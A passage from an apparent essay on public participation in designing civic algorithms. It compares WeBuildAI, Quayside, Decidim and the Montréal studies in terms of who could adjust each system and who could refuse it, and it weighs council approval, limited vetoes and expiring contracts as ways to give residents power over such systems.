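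Good participation is also slow. WeBuildAI took a year for one charity, and the Montréal image project took two. WeBuildAI paid participants only $10 an hour, so most of the cost was probably the researchers' time. Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can reasonably design an algorithm alone if everyone agrees on what it should achieve. Where people disagree, spending little on the design process may lead to high costs later, as when Boston had to withdraw a finished timetable. Simulating residents would cost less but would not give actual residents a say.

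### Who could adjust, and who could refuse

In all four cases, the people taking part had more power to adjust a system than to refuse it.

| | What participants could adjust | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Quayside | The plan's conditions, by persuading the public agency | The agency or the company |
| WeBuildAI | The weights that ranked recipients | The charity, or a dispatcher for one delivery |
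| Decidim | City plans, through proposals, and some spending by vote | The council, except over projects that residents vote on |
| Montréal studies | The criteria and preferences used to train the models | Not tested |

People can sometimes refuse a public system individually, and *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that abstaining can be a form of participation. But someone who ignores a consultation about street sensors will still walk past them. Sidewalk Labs itself acknowledged that meaningful consent is hard or impossible to obtain for data collected in public places, so residents can refuse this kind of system only collectively.

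If every affected group had a veto, one street could block flood sensors that protect the whole district, and people who benefit from an unfair arrangement could block a fairer one. Approval by an elected council, as Green recommends, would reduce this danger. At Quayside, a vote before the agency signed its contract would also have let residents argue against the choice of partner. Councillors may still neglect a minority such as benefit recipients, so a group that bears most of the risk could have a weaker power than a veto, such as the power to delay a system until the council has answered its objections in public.

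The power to refuse also makes it easier to win changes. Waterfront Toronto could insist on limiting the project to 12 acres and keeping data under public control because it could let the contract lapse. Residents who can only advise depend on an official being willing to bargain for them.

Mushkani proposes that cities ban some uses of AI and buy other systems under contracts that expire unless the city decides to renew them. The Montréal studies did not test either measure. Most residents cannot judge a system until they have lived with it, and by then cities rarely ask them whether to keep it. If a contract expired after three years, officials would have to justify the system again to residents who now knew what it did.
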